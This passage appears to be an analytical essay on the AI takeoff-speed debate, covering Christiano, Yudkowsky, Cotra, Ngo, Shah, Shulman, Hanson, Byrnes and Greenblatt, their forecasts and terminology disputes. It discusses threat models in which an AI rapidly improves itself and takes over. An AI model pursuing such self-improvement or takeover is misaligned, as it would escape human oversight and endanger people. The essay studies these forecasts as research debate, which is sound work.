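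Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, thought that its case needed a fast takeoff and that Yudkowsky and Soares had barely argued for one. If AI improves gradually, people can study systems that are almost dangerous. The LessWrong review similarly argues that engineers only have to keep their safety methods working from each model to the next, with help from the models they already have, rather than carry them from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4 in one step. Takeoff speed still matters to the book's conclusion because it affects how much practice people get before the first attempt that has to succeed, though it does not settle whether that practice would be enough.

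### Cotra, Ngo, Shah, Shulman and Hanson

Cotra changed her timelines more explicitly than anyone else. In her 2020 biological anchors report, she put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She did so partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research. She had also become more optimistic that fairly ordinary training of language models would be enough, and had seen no major sign that scaling was failing. In a discussion published in November 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036.

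Her view of takeoff has changed less. It was already close to Christiano's in 2021, and her 2026 estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers fits the kind of gradual handover he expected.

In May 2023, Ngo proposed rating AI by the length of task on which it beats most human experts given the same amount of time. An AI might be generally intelligent for tasks that take a minute, then an hour, then a month. This makes general intelligence a matter of degree, which fits a continuous takeoff better than a sudden one. METR later based its time horizons on a similar idea. Ngo did not give a probability for a slow or fast takeoff.

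Shah was the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan for AI safety, published in April 2025. The plan assumes that AI capabilities will not jump discontinuously relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. It also allows for AI to speed up AI research, which could make progress very abrupt in calendar time. Both Christiano's accelerating doublings and a takeoff within a year would be consistent with the plan's assumption.

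Shulman described a takeoff of this kind to Patel in June 2023. He expected AIs to do research that improved the software they ran on, and then robots and factories to multiply fast enough for the economy to double in a year or less. Hanson was no more worried about a sudden takeoff than before. In March 2023 he listed the assumptions behind the scenario in which one AI quickly improves itself and takes over, and he thought it unlikely that they would all hold.

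### What readers made of the debate

In the reader survey under the September 2021 transcript, the median answer moved two points towards Yudkowsky on the nine-point scale, and the mean moved from 5.2 to 6.06.

One reader had expected the debate mainly to polarise people and barely change their average view. Another asked why anyone would expect people to move towards Christiano's view, since he had "made almost no arguments" while Yudkowsky made many. In the transcript, Christiano was mostly trying to find a bet. One respondent had not changed his mind at all because he found the text so confusing.

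Readers were also unsure how to react to a one-sided set of arguments. One explained that the transcript contained some new points in Yudkowsky's favour, but that he had expected better ones. The new points should therefore move his own model of AI towards Yudkowsky, while the lack of better ones should move his overall judgement away, and a single number from 1 to 9 can't record both changes.

### Better names for "slow"

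In September 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, called "slow takeoff" a terrible term for something that might bring powerful AI sooner. He suggested replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". Astral Codex Ten had already made the point that continuous progress can still be fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but still steep.

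Greenblatt disliked the new words because a smooth takeoff can also be very short. In his example, training an AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³ operations, and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. If developers roughly triple their computing power each year, superintelligence arrives about a year after the first transformative AI, without any break in the trend. He cared most about the length of that interval and suggested calling it a long or short "duration". Others preferred the briefer "long takeoff" and "short takeoff", but one reader objected that these sound too much like long and short timelines.

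Another participant wanted to measure takeoff speed relative to how fast people can keep up. Humans may keep up with progress that would overwhelm anyone today if they can use each new AI, learn from it and use it to understand the next. Otherwise, even a fairly long takeoff will leave them behind.

Some people would rather drop the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff." In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists them among the widely used concepts he considers bad, because they are unclear and people define them in several ways. The main difficulty is that Christiano's test combines how steadily AI improves, how long the dangerous period lasts, and how quickly the economy responds. His own reported change to 40% shows why it helps to separate the three.

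### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

By 2025 few AI safety researchers still defended the old scenario in which a small team's program suddenly becomes superintelligent. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that he still believed it, though his colleagues now tended to laugh at it. He expects "a sharp localized takeoff" in which a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI appears in an unprepared world.

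He expects language models to level off while they are still mainly assisting people, and another type of AI to overtake them. His argument therefore does not require language models to improve suddenly. His main evidence that a better method exists is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and needs far less data than a language model. Humans also invented science and industry without anyone to imitate.

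Byrnes had explained the difference to Christiano in 2023. General intelligence can mean knowing how to do many things or being able to work out things one doesn't know, and he considered the second ability essential. Language models recombine ideas from their training data extremely well, but he doubted that they could invent new concepts, correct their own mistakes, permanently learn the results, and repeat the process indefinitely without going wrong. A system that could do all this would keep discovering things, much as AlphaZero got better at Go by playing against itself. He thought radically superhuman AI might arrive less than two years after people widely knew how to build such a system.

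Byrnes concedes that someone would usually have found a method this profitable already, but gives examples of late discoveries, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and a baseball bat with more of its weight where the ball hits, which became popular in 2025.

Greenblatt's reply is the strongest because it does not assume that language models will reach superintelligence. He thought that if AI arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that language models would be the main route to automating AI research. But he expected a new method to develop gradually too, because the first version of a technology usually works badly and developers need a lot of computing power to reach a new level of ability before they learn to do it with less. He thought there was about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence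 in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had powerful AI.

He thought less extreme surprises were more likely. He gave a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance to one at any time before extreme superintelligence. At the pace he assumed, each year of progress was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 20, so two years were equivalent to multiplying it by 400.

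This reply weakens the case for a small team in a basement more than the case for a sudden takeoff. If a small team discovers a promising method, a large company can copy it and run it on a hundred thousand chips, so the small team probably won't keep its lead. But the many chips already in data centres could also make the new method improve faster. Byrnes's prediction depends on how bad the first working version is and how long it stays bad, and progress in language models is only indirect evidence about that.

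Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and others have adjusted their forecasts as language models improved, but Byrnes has had less reason to. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different AI to come next, although new versions of Claude Code had surprised his interviewer with their ability and good behaviour.

### Was Yudkowsky's view impossible to refute?

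Christiano's sharpest criticism of the fast-takeoff view was that it "practically just says 'anything goes' until right at the end". Smooth progress is consistent with the view because the jump could still be ahead, and any surprise looks like the sort of thing Yudkowsky expected. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly objects that many of Yudkowsky's warnings apply only to AI that is "sufficiently powerful" or "far out-of-distribution", and that he rarely says where those conditions begin. It concludes that Christiano made the better forecasts. In 2022, for example, Christiano expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and scientists to use it as a collaborator well before it could carry out large projects alone.

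Yudkowsky usually answers that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path, and that one can likewise argue that superintelligence would be lethal without forecasting the AI products of 2024. He also thought that if Christiano believed the future was fairly predictable, Christiano could publish his own predictions for the next five years and earn credit when they came true, without Yudkowsky taking part. Christiano replied that a list of correct predictions would mean little unless someone with the opposing view had also given probabilities.

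The rocket comparison works better for a claim about danger than for one about takeoff speed, which is a claim about the path. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff is also predicting that AI will not have transformed the economy beforehand. Byrnes, who expected a sudden takeoff, disputed this in 2023. He said his belief implied nothing about the revenue of ordinary AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought everyone should have foreseen AI revenue of $1 billion a year, because the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion. Christiano accepted that ordinary AI might stop somewhere below a world-changing level, but asked for a probability distribution over where it would stop. He argued that if Byrnes thought $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible, Byrnes should be able to explain why.

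A reader offered Yudkowsky a better defence, suggesting that mental work might come in a weak form, which language models can do, and a strong form, which leads to open-ended discovery. Impressive products would then be only mild evidence against him. He could accept two bits of such evidence, which would cut his odds by a factor of four, and still think a fast takeoff much more likely than a slow one. Someone who started at 95% would end at 83%. Christiano agreed that one such change need not be decisive, but he thought that forecasters with strong views had to keep track of how many they made. Halving the odds ten times would lower 99.9% to about 50%.

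He admitted that, before takeoff, his method can count rising revenue as evidence against a sudden jump but can't count any comparable observation as evidence for one. He compared this to two people who agree that the world will end by a certain date. One expects it to end exactly on that date, while the other thinks any earlier moment is equally likely. Each day the world doesn't end is evidence against the second person's view, even if that view is right.

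The charge also needs qualifying, because critics disagree about what Yudkowsky originally predicted. One commenter on the LessWrong review remembered MIRI's older writing as implying that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and said that relying on it would have led him to bad forecasts. Another pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI and global risk, which explicitly left the speed open and argued that people had to be able to cope with the fastest plausible case. Christiano's record also had flaws, including his Olympiad forecast.

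Yudkowsky did make some checkable predictions. Besides the Olympiad bet, he opened a Manifold market in September 2022 on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter on the review, he bet the probability down to 25%. The market tests his pessimism about understanding AI, but not his view of takeoff. That view would be wrong if AI gradually took over AI research at several companies and world output doubled over four years before anything more abrupt happened. This evidence would arrive too late to be of much use to anyone deciding how to prepare.
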